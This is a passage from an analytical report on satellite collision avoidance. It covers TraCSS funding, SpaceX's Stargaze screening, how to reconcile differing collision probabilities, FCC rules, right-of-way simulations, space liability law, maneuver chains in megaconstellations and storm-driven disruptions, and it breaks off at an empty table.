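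The office had planned a full release for early 2026. In August, Jewett (2026) reported in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that the release had not happened. The office still called its users pilot users in December.

The office's funding has been in dispute since early 2025. The office had $65 million in 2024, most of it for TraCSS. A congressional letter published by Rep. Lieu's office cites reports that the White House budget office then held that funding to $37 million. For fiscal year 2026, the White House requested $10 million, none of it for TraCSS, arguing that private companies were ready to take over. Breaking Defense's *Appropriators restore funding for Commerce’s TraCSS spacewatch effort* (2025) reported that a Senate committee instead backed $60 million.

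The Commerce Department requested $11 million for 2027. It wanted to stop work on TraCSS while it developed a "new operating and financial structure", possibly with user fees, according to SpaceNews' *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*. A House bill would again restore the funding, SpaceNews' *House bill restores funding for TraCSS* reports. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House hearing that work was continuing on 2026 money, FedScoop reported.

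If the public service charged user fees, a university with one satellite would have an obvious reason to pick SpaceX's free service instead. The White House's argument for private services also has a gap. It depended on companies building on the tracking data the military gives away, so taxpayers would still pay for the radars.

Critics are suspicious of Elon Musk's role. Democracy Now!'s *Las fuerzas armadas de EE.UU. otorgan a SpaceX acceso a los datos* (2026) notes that the Department of Government Efficiency, which Musk led, dismissed dozens of TraCSS staff in 2025. SpaceX announced a competing service less than a year later. Musk had a conflict of interest, but that is not evidence that he singled out TraCSS. According to The Space Review, the program manager was back within days, and the government was firing probationary employees in many agencies at the time.

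### Speed against dependence

SpaceX has the stronger case on speed. No other service combines continuous tracking with screening in under a minute, and the 60 m encounter shows why an operator might want both. The platform is also free, which helps small operators that cannot afford commercial tracking.

Critics worry about relying on a company that is also a competitor. Cole Donovan, who used to work on TraCSS, compared SpaceX to a trucking company that controls all the traffic lights and can turn them red when a rival wants to pass. The comparison goes too far, because SpaceX's platform issues warnings but cannot order anyone to stop, and a false warning could disturb its own satellites too. But more than half of all active satellites belong to Starlink, so SpaceX is often one of the two parties in the encounters it screens. When OneWeb and SpaceX disagreed in 2021 about the risk of an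 encounter between their satellites, each could cite military warnings. If both had relied on SpaceX's platform, SpaceX would have supplied all the evidence. A rival that submits trial paths also has to trust SpaceX not to look at them.

SpaceX's best answer is that it does not ask anyone to rely on it alone. It publishes Starlink's ephemerides on a public website, sends them to several screening services, and tells other operators that their own predictions are the most reliable source. An operator can use both SpaceX's platform and TraCSS, and intermediaries make this easier. Satcat's *Starlink Integration*, for example, describes how Satcat forwards an operator's path to SpaceX.

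Richard DalBello, former head of the Office of Space Commerce, welcomed Stargaze but still wants "a neutral, standards-based backbone that isn't tied to any single operator's platform". Neutrality would help most in a dispute, when both sides need a record kept by a third party. But it doesn't improve the data, and a neutral service that is four hours behind can still miss an important burn.

Neither SpaceX nor the US government can promise much continuity. SpaceX says its platform will always be free, but it can change the terms. In October 2026 Musk admitted that he had deliberately restricted Starlink's internet service over Ukraine, after first saying that the US government was behind it. That was a different service in a war, but it shows how quickly one company's management can change something that others depend on. Funding for TraCSS is contested every year, and the government provides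 the service "as is", with no warranty and immunity from lawsuits for itself. Space-Track can also fail, and SpaceX blames one outage there for three of its 22 failed avoidances. An operator is safer if its software can switch services without a redesign.

Free services may also leave operators with fewer alternatives. Gabriel Swiney of the Office of Space Commerce said at a conference that he would watch how Stargaze and similar offers affect smaller companies that sell their data. If those companies closed, operators would lose some of the few trackers that are independent of both SpaceX and the military. TraCSS is also free, but it offers only basic services and buys some commercial data.

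### The exchange with the military

In September 2026 the private and public services became harder to separate. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026), drawing on Breaking Defense, reports that SpaceX gives Stargaze observations to the Space Force and receives part of the military's High Accuracy Catalog. The military had long restricted this catalog because it could reveal how well the US tracks other countries' satellites. The Space Force said it has similar exchanges with several companies, that nothing in them is classified, and that they cover part of what it already gives TraCSS. An unnamed official said SpaceX may use the data in its own operations but not for commercial benefit.

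Competing trackers feared that the data would improve Stargaze anyway, though they had no evidence that it had. The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see how SpaceX must separate running its fleet from running its platform. The exchange should make both catalogs more accurate, but it could also make them less independent. Agreement between a SpaceX warning and a military one would then be weaker confirmation than before.

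Chinese and Russian operators often share nothing already, and now they have another reason not to. A Chinese company that sends its planned burns to SpaceX has to assume that the US military may learn of them. TraCSS would do little to reassure the company, because the service runs on military software and publishes what it receives. Neither China nor Russia is among the 14 governments with accounts.

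A Chinese operator can avoid Starlink satellites without joining either platform, because Starlink's paths are public, but SpaceX still doesn't know what the Chinese satellite will do. The Office of Space Commerce envisions a network of national and regional centers that exchange information, which would let a Chinese operator deal with a Chinese center. Europe is already building its own. The EU has run a tracking partnership, EU SST, since 2016, and its space agency, EUSPA, has issued a tender for a *Space Traffic Coordination Platform (STCP)*. More centers would bring in more operators, but they would also produce more conflicting warnings.

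### When two services give different probabilities

American and European services already disagree. Hejduk, who has studied the differences, told Breaking Defense that they sometimes matter for an operator's decision, and added, "A man with two watches never knows what time it is." The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS-EU SST Joint Studies & Service Comparison* treats some disagreement as normal because the services use different data and methods.

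The operator should first rule out trivial causes. One service may have screened an older ephemeris that doesn't include the latest burn. The two services may also assume different sizes for the objects, and doubling the combined radius roughly quadruples Pc. If an operator's file has no covariance, SpaceX's platform leaves the Pc field empty, which departs from the standard for CDMs. Software that reads the empty field as zero will not move the satellite.

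Next, the operator should compare the predicted positions, because two very different probabilities can come from similar predictions. Suppose service A puts the miss at 200 m and service B puts it at 500 m in the same direction. Both give a standard deviation of 100 m, the combined radius is 10 m, and the operator's own position is exact. The approximation used earlier gives a Pc of 7 × 10⁻⁴ for A and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for B. They differ by a factor of more than 30,000, but the positions are only 300 m apart. The Mahalanobis distance shows whether that is surprising:

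D² = 300² / (100² + 100²) = 4.5

In the two dimensions of the encounter plane, D² should average 2, and chance alone produces 4.5 or more about one time in ten. The two predictions are compatible, so the operator can combine them. How it does so decides whether the satellite moves:

| Method | Pc | Threshold 10⁻⁴ | Threshold 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Move | Move |
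| Average the positions, if the tracking is independent (350 m, σ = 71 m) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Hold | Hold |
| Average the positions, if both rest on the same tracking (350 m, σ = 100 m) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Hold | Move |

Averaging the probabilities is the worst choice because it ignores the information about position in B's data. The other two rows differ only in whether the second service adds new evidence. An operator therefore has to know where each service gets its observations, which is harder to find out because the exchange between SpaceX and the Space Force is confidential.

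Now suppose that service A predicts the object will pass 200 m above the satellite and service B predicts it will pass 500 m below. D² is 24.5, and chance would produce a value that large only about five times in a million. At least one service is wrong, perhaps because it has missed a burn, so averaging the two predictions would be meaningless. The operator should ask for more tracking and call the other satellite's operator. It should also check how old each service's observations are, which Oktenli wants every alert to state.

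If the commitment point arrives first, the operator can look for a burn that is safe under both predictions. Dropping 500 m to avoid the object's position as predicted by A would put the satellite in the path predicted by B. Climbing 1 km would clear A's predicted position by 800 m and B's by 1.5 km, and would take a burn of about 27 cm per second half an orbit ahead. The operator should have both services screen the new path before it commits, which takes minutes with SpaceX's platform and TraCSS.

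Acting on whichever Pc is higher is simpler, and it suits a fleet that can maneuver easily. But each additional service adds false alarms, and the higher Pc doesn't indicate which way to move. An operator could let software handle compatible predictions and send incompatible ones to a person. If nobody answered, the software would make the burn that avoids a collision under both predictions. This would fit Oktenli's view that a machine's authority should narrow when models disagree.

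The other operator may be watching a different service and see only B's 2 × 10⁻⁸. It may then plan a routine burn without knowing that anyone is worried, so the first operator has to contact it whichever estimate is right. Both new services keep contact details for this purpose, although SpaceX recommends but does not require that operators list an email address and a phone number. Intermediaries can also obscure who operates a satellite. Unless an operator sets up its own SpaceX credentials, Satcat submits the satellite's path under the name of its parent company, Kayhan, and SpaceX's system then treats the satellite as Kayhan's.

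## Rules for automated maneuvers: reporting, right of way and liability

An operator can choose its own screening services, thresholds and software, but the country that licenses its satellites can attach conditions. SpaceX volunteered to report on the safety of its Starlink fleet twice a year, and the FCC made this a condition in its orders of April 2021 for the first-generation satellites and December 2022 for the second. The FCC asks how many conjunctions SpaceX identified, how many led to a maneuver or to contact with another operator, what difficulties arose, and which satellites the company retired.

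In its July 2026 report, SpaceX complains that few other operators have to publish maneuver figures. It cannot compare its 36 to 46 maneuvers per satellite per year with the rest of the industry's, and it argues that one-sided reporting could mislead the public about which fleets are risky. This is a fair point, since Starlink's maneuvers make headlines partly because so few other companies have to report theirs. SpaceX wants the same reporting rules to cover operators that hold foreign licenses but sell services in the United States. It also wants a regulator to check the quality of the ephemerides that operators share.

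### The FCC's rules of July 2026

The FCC met part of this request on July 22, 2026. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) replaces the old satellite licensing rules with a new set called Part 100. The main purpose is speed, and the FCC will presume that an application is acceptable if it complies with the rules. But the order also extends half-yearly safety reports to operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit, the high ring where satellites stay above one spot on the equator. Several other provisions bear directly on collision avoidance:

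| Subject | What operators must do | What the FCC only encourages or has yet to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | File a collision avoidance contact before operating, and update it within 10 days of a change | Making the contact available to other operators |
| Ephemeris | File it in good time with a tracking or screening provider | Filing every 8 hours in low Earth orbit, starting within 8 hours of deployment, and sharing the covariance |
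| Loss of control | Include satellites that can no longer maneuver in the half-yearly report | Telling the provider about such satellites, and about outages of collision avoidance |
| Safety report | Report conjunctions, retired satellites and reentries by January 1 and July 1 | Adding details of high-risk events and ephemeris quality, as NASA suggested |

The FCC had proposed that operators update their contact information within 48 hours of a change, but some objected that a change might fall on a weekend. The ten-day deadline is longer than the week that usually separates a first warning from the encounter, so an operator could comply and still be unreachable for an entire event. NASA, SpaceX and several others had asked for a contact who is available around the clock.

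Operators must file ephemerides, but the FCC has not yet decided how often. Suggestions ranged from NASA's three times a day for satellites at or below 500 km to once per second, which only the company Manifest Space wanted. The FCC's Space Bureau will decide the schedule, the format and which providers qualify.

The order also replaces applicants' certification that they would respond to a warning with a standing duty for operators to "take all possible steps to assess and mitigate the collision risk". Nobody could take every possible step for every warning, since nearly all warnings concern harmless passes. An operator whose software calculates Pc, compares it with a sensible threshold and leaves the satellite on its path can argue that it has assessed the risk and found nothing to mitigate. It is less clear whether an operator with a threshold of 10⁻³ could argue the same.

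According to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026), most of the FCC's licensing order takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, but some sections must await White House budget office review. The order's legal basis may change. CircleID's *Who Should Regulate Space?* describes a challenge from Congress to the FCC's authority over satellite safety. The FCC is a communications regulator that oversees satellites through their radio licenses.

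The new rules do not cover every operator SpaceX complains about. The duty to file a contact applies to foreign systems that have permission to serve American customers, but a Chinese constellation that serves only other countries does not need that permission. Internationally, little has changed since May 2026, when Samson wrote that operators were not required to act on a warning and had no common understanding of right of way.

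In June 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act that would also cover foreign operators selling services in Europe. The Commission planned for it to apply from 2030. Starlink has many European customers, so it would have to satisfy both US and EU regulators.

### What four operators promised each other

In May 2026, without waiting for regulators to agree, Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX signed the third version of *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators*. They drew it up with the help of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a technical society. Eutelsat merged with OneWeb after OneWeb's 2021 dispute with SpaceX, so both sides of that dispute are now signatories.

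They ask operators to share predicted paths "without restriction", including planned burns and a realistic covariance, generally at least three times a day in low Earth orbit. A satellite should move if Pc is still above 10⁻⁴ at the commitment point. The signatories ask operators only to consider a stricter threshold of 10⁻⁵ if a collision would produce more than 50 fragments. The Iridium collision produced well over a thousand, so the stricter value ought to apply to most encounters between two working satellites of any size.

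They ask little of automated systems in particular. Operators should be ready to explain their autonomous systems and maneuvering habits to one another, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. An appendix suggests questions to ask when two operators have to settle a conjunction:

- Does software plan and carry out your avoidance maneuvers?
- At what Pc or miss distance do you move?
- How long before closest approach do you decide, and when do you burn?
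- What do you do if one screening service reports a problem and another does not?

OneWeb's engineers got some of these answers from SpaceX only the day before the 2021 encounter. It would help operators a great deal to have them months earlier. However, unlike NASA, the signatories do not ask that a person be able to pause the software. They also do not ask operators to test how two automated fleets behave together.

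Their advice on right of way is not quite consistent. The parts on design and disposal give a satellite passing through other operators' orbits default responsibility for avoidance. The part on early orbit gives the operators of nearby satellites on station only a "greater say in which party maneuvers", because the operator of a heavily automated fleet may prefer to move its own satellites. The looser version suits Starlink, but two computers cannot apply it unless their operators have already decided what a greater say means.

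These practices are all voluntary. The signatories call some of them aspirational and argue that guidelines generally work better than fixed regulations, which can lock in old technology. SpaceX therefore wants regulators to require all operators to disclose their practices but leave them considerable freedom in choosing those practices. That position is coherent, but a disclosure requirement doesn't establish whether a satellite should move or in which direction.

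### Five right-of-way rules in a simulation

With a fixed right-of-way rule, operators would know in advance who has to move. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, by Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, compares such rules by simulating a year of traffic among 5,824 working satellites in low Earth orbit, starting from their positions in January 2023.

If the probability of collision exceeded 10⁻⁵ three days before an encounter, the rule determined which satellite had to move. That satellite maneuvered one day before the encounter, aiming to pass 10 km from the other, and later returned to its original position. In a tie, the satellite with the lower catalog number, usually the older one, moved. The simulation included no debris, and the results exclude encounters between satellites of the same large constellation.

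| Who moves | Maneuvers | University | Civil government | Military | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heavier satellite | 9,747 | 0% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 88.2% |
| The lighter satellite | 9,716 | 2.1% | 11.5% | 3.7% | 82.6% |
| Government first, military before civil | 9,534 | 0.2% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 85.5% |
| Commercial and university first | 10,168 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| The American satellite | 9,805 | 2.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 81.9% |
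| *Share of all satellites* | | *3.2%* | *6.8%* | *3.7%* | *86.3%* |

The right-of-way rule hardly changes the total number of maneuvers, but it does affect how they are distributed. Borowitz and colleagues conclude that having the lighter satellite move spreads the burden more evenly and uses less fuel than having the heavier one move.

The fuel for a small maneuver is roughly

fuel ≈ m · Δv / (g · Isp)

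where m is the satellite's mass, Δv the change in speed, g = 9.81 m/s², and Isp the specific impulse, a measure of how efficiently a thruster uses propellant. The researchers assumed an Isp of 200 seconds for conventional thrusters and 5,000 for the low-thrust kind that many large constellations use. A change of 1 m/s then costs a 260 kg Starlink satellite about 5 grams of propellant. It would cost a 2,000 kg satellite with conventional thrusters about a kilogram. Under the heavier-moves rule, older satellites with inefficient thrusters account for much of the extra fuel.

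Which rule spreads maneuvers more evenly depends on how one measures evenness. If one adds up the gaps between each owner type's share of maneuvers and its share of satellites, the total is slightly smaller under the heavier-moves rule. The lighter-moves rule looks more even when satellites are compared individually. Under the heavier-moves rule, a cluster of Starlink satellites has to move repeatedly because they outweigh many of their neighbors. When the lighter satellite moves, the maneuvers are spread over many more operators.

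The fuel result also needs checking. According to the study's totals, an average avoidance maneuver by a civil government satellite requires a speed change of 0.12 m/s under the heavier-moves rule and 2.7 m/s under the lighter-moves rule. The researchers do not explain this difference. They report that the choice of thruster changes the figure by about 20%, which is far too little to account for it. If one of the totals is wrong and the researchers also used it in the fuel estimate, the fuel comparison could change.

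The simulation tested every rule under favorable conditions, with all satellites able to maneuver, all operators perfectly informed, and everyone complying. The lighter-moves rule assigned 207 maneuvers to university satellites, many of which have no thrusters in reality. The researchers also found that public databases lacked masses for some satellites and gave conflicting masses for others, so they had to compile their own list. Two operators using different databases could each conclude that the other's satellite was lighter, and neither would move.

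Under the *Rules of the Road* of Satcat, an operating service, responsibility depends first on how well each satellite can maneuver. Operators then declare their intentions by labeling the ephemerides they upload. Satellites with automated avoidance don't need a declaration, because Satcat marks them as "assumed to mitigate". That assumption would be wrong if the operator had switched the software off, as SpaceX did for OneWeb, or if the collision probability were below the software's threshold. If both satellites are automated, Satcat assumes that both will act. An upload labeled as a maintenance burn also appears to other operators as an intention to mitigate, even if the operator planned the burn for another reason. Satcat treats its categories as advice and tells operators who cannot follow them to contact each other.

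### A satellite low on fuel

Under the lighter-moves rule, a 150 kg satellite at 550 km has to make nearly every avoidance burn, because most of its neighbors are heavier. Some satellites in the simulation moved more than 40 times in a year. At 0.12 m/s each, 40 burns use about 5 m/s of delta-v, enough to lower the satellite's orbit by nearly 9 km. Returning to its place after each burn uses more propellant. If the satellite has just enough propellant left to bring it down at the end of its life, after a few such years its operator may be unable to dispose of it, and everyone else will have to avoid it.

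The rule therefore needs an exception, but outsiders cannot check how much fuel a satellite has left, so any operator could claim to be low on fuel to avoid moving. A regulator could accept the claim only if the operator had published it before the conjunction arose, which would also let the neighbor's software determine that its own satellite must move. The regulator could also require operators to begin disposing of any satellite they declare too low on fuel to give way. This would discourage false claims and stop operators from using the exception to keep an aging satellite in service for years while their neighbors maneuver around it.

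The four signatories of the best practices want operators to launch satellites with enough fuel for the expected conjunctions, but this does not help satellites already in orbit.

### A satellite with poor tracking data

Poor tracking dilutes Pc, so a right-of-way rule may never come into play. Take a combined radius of 10 m and an uncertainty of 2 km in each direction. Even if the predicted miss is zero, Pc is only

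10² / (2 × 2,000²) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

which is below the usual threshold of 10⁻⁴. Neither satellite has to move, whichever one the rule would have chosen.

A Starlink satellite would react, because its threshold is 3 × 10⁻⁷. But it would need a predicted miss distance of about 5.5 km to bring Pc below that threshold, compared with 440 m if the uncertainty were 100 m. The required separation is the same whichever satellite moves, because Pc depends on their combined uncertainty.

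When one of the two satellites is poorly tracked, it makes sense to separate the duty to maneuver from the duty to supply good data. The operator with the poor data would have to supply a better ephemeris by a set time. If it failed, the other operator would move and could report the failure to a regulator. Assigning the maneuver to the poorly tracked satellite is risky, since its operator may not know where it is or where the burn will take it, but simply giving it the right of way would reward the operator for bad data. A fixed rule based on mass or ownership cannot assign duties this way, because the quality of the data can change between warnings.

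### Fault under the Liability Convention

If two satellites collide in orbit, the 1972 Liability Convention makes a state liable for damage to another state's satellite only if the damage is due to its own fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible. For an American satellite, those persons would include a company such as SpaceX. Liability for damage on the ground is absolute, so a state whose satellite falls on a house has to compensate the owner's country even if nobody made a mistake.

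Liability falls on the launching state, which can be the state that launched the satellite, the state that arranged the launch, or the state from whose territory or facility it was launched. A satellite can have several launching states. Iridium 33, for example, was American but flew on a Russian rocket from Kazakhstan. Only states can bring claims under the Liability Convention, and they normally have a year to do so. If diplomacy fails, a commission can hear the case, but its decision is binding only if the states have agreed to that.

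Because the government would have to pay a successful claim, regulators have an interest in recovering the money. The FCC asked for comments on an indemnification rule, under which the operator would reimburse the government (Federal Register, 2020). It also asked for comments on maneuverability requirements and the collision risk of multi-satellite systems.

The Convention does not cover damage that a launching state's satellite does to that state's own nationals. If a SpaceX Starlink satellite hit one of Iridium's, the two American companies would have to rely on domestic law, contracts and insurance. This exclusion matters because most active satellites are American (11,671 of 15,454 in mid-April 2026, by Samson's count).

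The Convention leaves fault undefined, and there is no ruling on a satellite collision to fill the gap. Neither the United States nor Russia brought a claim over the 2009 collision. Lawyers have two main ways of reading the word:

- **Breach of a duty.** A state is at fault only if it, or an operator it answers for, broke a binding international obligation. Since no treaty sets a maneuver threshold or a right of way, fault would be hard to prove.
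- **Lack of due care.** A state is at fault if its operator did less than a reasonably careful operator would have done. Voluntary guidelines and license conditions then count as evidence of what careful operators do.

The narrower reading of "fault" protects operators from standards they never accepted, but it would leave most victims without compensation and give the Convention's liability rule for collisions in orbit little effect. The broader reading gives the term some practical meaning, though it may make companies reluctant to sign best practices that a claimant could later use against them. A more radical proposal would make states liable for automated satellites even without fault, because a victim can rarely find out how the software reached its decision. That would require a new agreement, since the Convention clearly requires fault for collisions in orbit.

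### When software made the decision

**The software followed its threshold.** Suppose a satellite holds its course because a Pc of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is below its threshold of 10⁻⁴, and then it collides. On the narrower reading, there is no fault. On the broader one, the operator can point out that it used the industry's usual value. The claimant would reply that people chose that value and should have chosen a lower one for a fleet with hundreds of thousands of conjunctions or for a collision that would produce a large debris cloud.

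An operator that publishes a stricter threshold and a default may create expectations that it would have avoided by staying silent. A Starlink satellite that held its course at a collision probability of 10⁻⁵ would still be well within usual practice. But a claimant that had not maneuvered its own satellite because of SpaceX's published threshold and default could argue that it had relied on them.

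**The software failed to move the satellite.** Careful operators also have broken thrusters and software bugs, so a failure alone does not prove carelessness. Much would depend on whether the operator had tested the system, knew about the defect, and warned others that avoidance was not working. The FCC requires American operators to take all possible steps, and that duty could also count against them. A breach would be a matter for the FCC and would not automatically establish fault under the Convention, but a claimant would surely cite it. A claimant would have less to cite against an operator licensed in a country with no such rule, even though that operator's conduct might be worse.

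If an operator's ephemeris puts its satellite 5 km from its true position, another operator's software that relies on the file may fail to order a needed maneuver. The operator that supplied the file would have a weak claim, and a commission could reduce or refuse compensation because that operator contributed to the accident. The outcome is less clear if the operator using the file had reason to distrust it. A claimant could cite SpaceX's complaints to the FCC about bad ephemerides to argue that the company knew about the problem and should have corrected for it.

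Responsibility could also be shared. If two automated satellites maneuver into each other, each operator may have acted sensibly on the information it had, and both may have failed to announce their burns. If the debris hits a third country's satellite and both launching states were at fault, that country can claim full compensation from either one. The two states would divide the cost according to their degree of fault.

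In each of these cases the claimant has to prove what information the software had and when. Half-yearly totals are of little use for that. An archive of ephemerides and CDMs would show which paths the operators had announced and what warnings they had received. Only the software's log would show why the satellite moved or held its course, and the accused operator keeps that log.

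## Whether many safe local decisions make a safe orbit

Right-of-way rules and liability claims deal with one encounter at a time. Avoidance software mostly does too, moving a satellite when that satellite's own risk is too high. But the burn can also bring the satellite closer to a neighbor, invalidate other operators' predictions, or add to the warnings for other satellites. Even two satellites can cancel out each other's burns, and a megaconstellation has thousands that may react to one another.

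### Can one dodge set off many more?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, argue that avoidance maneuvers spread through a fleet like braking in dense traffic. A satellite slows down to let a piece of debris pass, which narrows the gap to the satellite behind it. That one slows down too, and so does the next. If each brakes slightly harder than the one in front, a small correction grows as it travels down the line. (A satellite "slows down" in this sense by climbing to a higher orbit.)

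Their model places the satellites of one shell in a ring. All of them follow the same policy, which sets each satellite's acceleration from three things: the gap to the neighbor ahead, its own speed, and that neighbor's speed. For small departures from the intended layout, the policy reduces to

acceleration = α₁ · (gap error) − α₂ · (own speed error) + α₃ · (neighbor's speed error)

where the α values measure how strongly the satellite reacts to each. The ring is stable if every satellite eventually returns to its proper speed and spacing. For a ring of any size, this requires

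α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0

with α₁ positive and α₂ larger than α₃. A satellite that reacts strongly to a shrinking gap (large α₁) and only weakly to its own speed (small α₂) will overshoot.

Suppose α₂ is 0.3 and α₃ is 0.1, in arbitrary units. If α₁ is 0.02, the left side is 0.04 and disturbances die out. If α₁ is 0.06, the left side is −0.04 and the worst kind of disturbance grows by nearly 6% from each satellite to the next, so after 22 satellites it is 3.4 times as large. An operator could avoid this by making the satellites react more gently, but Chen and colleagues calculate that the satellites would then need more space between them, so fewer would fit.

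To test the theory, the researchers used 16.8 million public conjunction reports and about 14.4 billion satellite positions that SpaceX published between December 2022 and January 2024, one per satellite per minute. SpaceX does not publish its maneuver policy, so they estimated the three α values from how the satellites moved. The estimates consistently violated the stability condition, mainly because α₁ was about a hundred times larger than α₂² and α₃².

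Chen and colleagues then searched for actual chains of maneuvers. In June 2023, the NASA satellite TROPICS-07 approached Starlink-2068 with a collision probability of 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, above Starlink's threshold at the time. They traced a chain of 22 further maneuvers from this encounter, and a chain of 27 from an encounter with a piece of Cosmos 1408 debris. Overall, they classified 81.4% of the maneuvers between Starlink satellites as parts of such chains.

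### How well the chains fit Starlink's planning

In the model, each satellite responds only to its most threatening neighbor. Starlink's software instead checks a planned path against every object in its uploaded warnings, so it would normally reject a burn that created a new danger for a neighbor. A chain could still start if the neighbor had changed its plan since the last upload.

The model also leaves out the box in which each working satellite has to stay. A satellite in a box returns to its assigned place as well as reacting to the one ahead, which can stop disturbances from growing. In the unstable example above, adding a pull toward the assigned place that is as strong as the reaction to the gap makes the worst disturbance shrink by about 29% at each satellite instead of growing by 6%.

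Those boxes make the search for chains unreliable too. Chen and colleagues count a maneuver as part of a chain if one satellite's move narrows the gap to a neighbor and the neighbor later slows down, widening it again. As they describe it, the test has no time limit and requires no minimum Pc between the two satellites. But Starlink satellites often correct their orbits daily, so a neighbor could pass the test by coincidence. If 95% of neighbors did, the average chain would contain 19 follow-up maneuvers even if no satellite had reacted to another. Running the same search from satellites that had not dodged anything would show how many chains arise by chance, but the researchers report no such comparison.

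The starting points are also uncertain. A satellite counts as having dodged if its average orbital height differs from the prediction by at least 1 km and a public report gives a Pc of 10⁻⁵ or more. At 550 km, changing height by 1 km takes a burn of about 0.55 m/s, nearly twice the sample burn of May 2026, so the test misses ordinary small dodges.

SpaceX's own totals show little evidence of runaway growth in this period. The fleet's half-yearly count of avoidance maneuvers fell slightly during 2023, although Chen and colleagues found that maneuvers between first-generation satellites kept increasing. They also suggest that the joint test with NASA's Starling changed Starlink's behavior in mid-2023, but that test did not begin until 2024.

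None of this rules out chains of maneuvers, in which one burn leads to another. Gopalan and Honnappa cite the 2024 result as evidence that such chains can occur, but do not test that claim themselves. SpaceX could settle the question by publishing the reason for each burn, as it did in its sample file.

### Watching the satellite behind as well

Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite should also react to the neighbor behind it. The satellite's software would run the existing policy twice, once for each neighbor, and subtract the second result from the first. If two satellites drew closer together, the one behind would slow down slightly and the one ahead would speed up slightly. The ring would then behave like a chain of springs and shock absorbers, in which a disturbance spreads both ways and fades. Engineers had already proposed the same idea for preventing traffic jams among self-driving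 cars.

The satellites would need no new hardware and no central controller. In a replay of the Starlink data, two-sided control cut the extra maneuvers per outside encounter by 80.41% on average. The researchers report that this extends the network's lifetime eightfold. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a uniform cut of that size would make a fixed maneuver budget last at most 5.1 times as long.

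The eightfold gain also assumes that maneuvers limit a satellite's life. Chen and colleagues assume each satellite can make 350. At the rate SpaceX reported in 2023, about 12 a year, that would last 29 years, far longer than the roughly five years these satellites usually serve. At the 2026 rate for second-generation satellites, 46 a year, it would last under eight years, so the limit is starting to matter.

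The proof that two-sided control needs no minimum spacing is incomplete. It adds up the speed errors of all the satellites in the ring, so it misses disturbances that sum to zero, such as one satellite speeding up while another slows down by the same amount. Working through those cases confirms that the disturbances fade, but the distances between satellites shrink and widen before they settle, so the satellites still need some room.

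### Half the satellites move at once

The clearest case of local decisions causing trouble for everyone came from routine orbit corrections. On May 10, 2024, the largest geomagnetic storm in over 20 years reached the Earth. Such storms heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites down. *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm* (Parker and Linares, 2024) estimates, using an atmospheric model, that the air at 400 km became up to six times as dense within 12 hours.

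Forecasters had expected a storm but not one of this size. The usual index of magnetic activity rose to 400, and even the forecast issued the day before was 100 to 300 too low. When the storm had mostly passed, the forecast was far too high. One satellite that Parker and Linares followed, Kanopus-V 3, had been sinking by 38 m a day and began to sink by 180 m. If an operator had predicted its path from the old rate, the error along its track after one day would have been about

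¾ × 95 × 0.142 km × 1² ≈ 10 km

where 95 is the angle in radians that the satellite covers in a day and 0.142 km is the extra daily loss of height.

Before the storm, about 300 of the nearly 10,000 active satellites in low Earth orbit were raising their orbits at any given time. Afterward, thousands of satellites, nearly half of all those active, did so at once. Most were Starlink satellites, whose software had detected the loss of altitude and was correcting it. No comparable wave followed the great storm of October 2003, when far fewer satellites were in orbit and operators had little automation of this kind.

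Each correction made sense for its own satellite, because satellites that sink at different rates lose their spacing. But operators could not have planned the burns more than a few hours ahead, and military screening covers the next seven days. Many of the predicted conjunctions therefore no longer applied, and screening had to start again from the new positions. Parker and Linares conclude that identifying conjunctions was very difficult or impossible during the storm and in the days after.

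A storm also makes operators with different thresholds act more differently. If the uncertainty grows to 3 km in each direction and the combined radius is 10 m, an operator with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ never moves, while a fleet with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ moves for any predicted pass within about 5.6 km. The cautious fleet therefore makes many more burns just when others are least able to predict where its satellites will go.

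No satellites are known to have collided, and the storm did some good by pulling debris down. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites* (2024) counts 58 objects that reentered the atmosphere between May 8 and 15, twelve of them Starlink satellites. The hourly uploads and one-minute screenings that SpaceX has since introduced would shorten a similar disruption, but they can't correct a bad drag forecast or locate a satellite whose operator shares no data. A fleet operator could also loosen the boxes during a storm or spread the corrections over several days. Either would require a fleet-wide decision, because a single satellite's position doesn't show how many others are about to maneuver.

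### If every satellite stopped maneuvering

During the storm, satellites could still maneuver. Thiele, Boley and colleagues designed the CRASH Clock, introduced in *An Orbital House of Cards*, to estimate how long it would take for two objects to come close enough to collide if they could not. (CRASH stands for Collision Realization And Significant Harm.)

The calculation treats objects in orbit like molecules in a gas. The researchers divide low Earth orbit into shells 1 km thick and count the cataloged objects in each. For satellites meeting one another in a given shell, the expected rate of dangerous approaches is

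Γ = ½ · n² · A · v · V

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, A the area within which an approach counts as dangerous, v the average relative speed and V the volume. The factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice. For the crowded 30 km around Starlink's altitude of 550 km in June 2025, this gives

½ × (2 × 10⁻⁷)² × (3 × 10⁻⁴) × 10 × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per second

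or one every 11 days. Adding up the rates for all shells and all kinds of objects, and taking the inverse, gives the Clock. Because n is squared, doubling the satellites in a shell cuts the time between their dangerous approaches to a quarter.

The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page lists the values up to March 2026, and *An Orbital House of Cards* adds the May value. The last column gives 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ is the Clock value and t is one day.

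| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a dangerous approach within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
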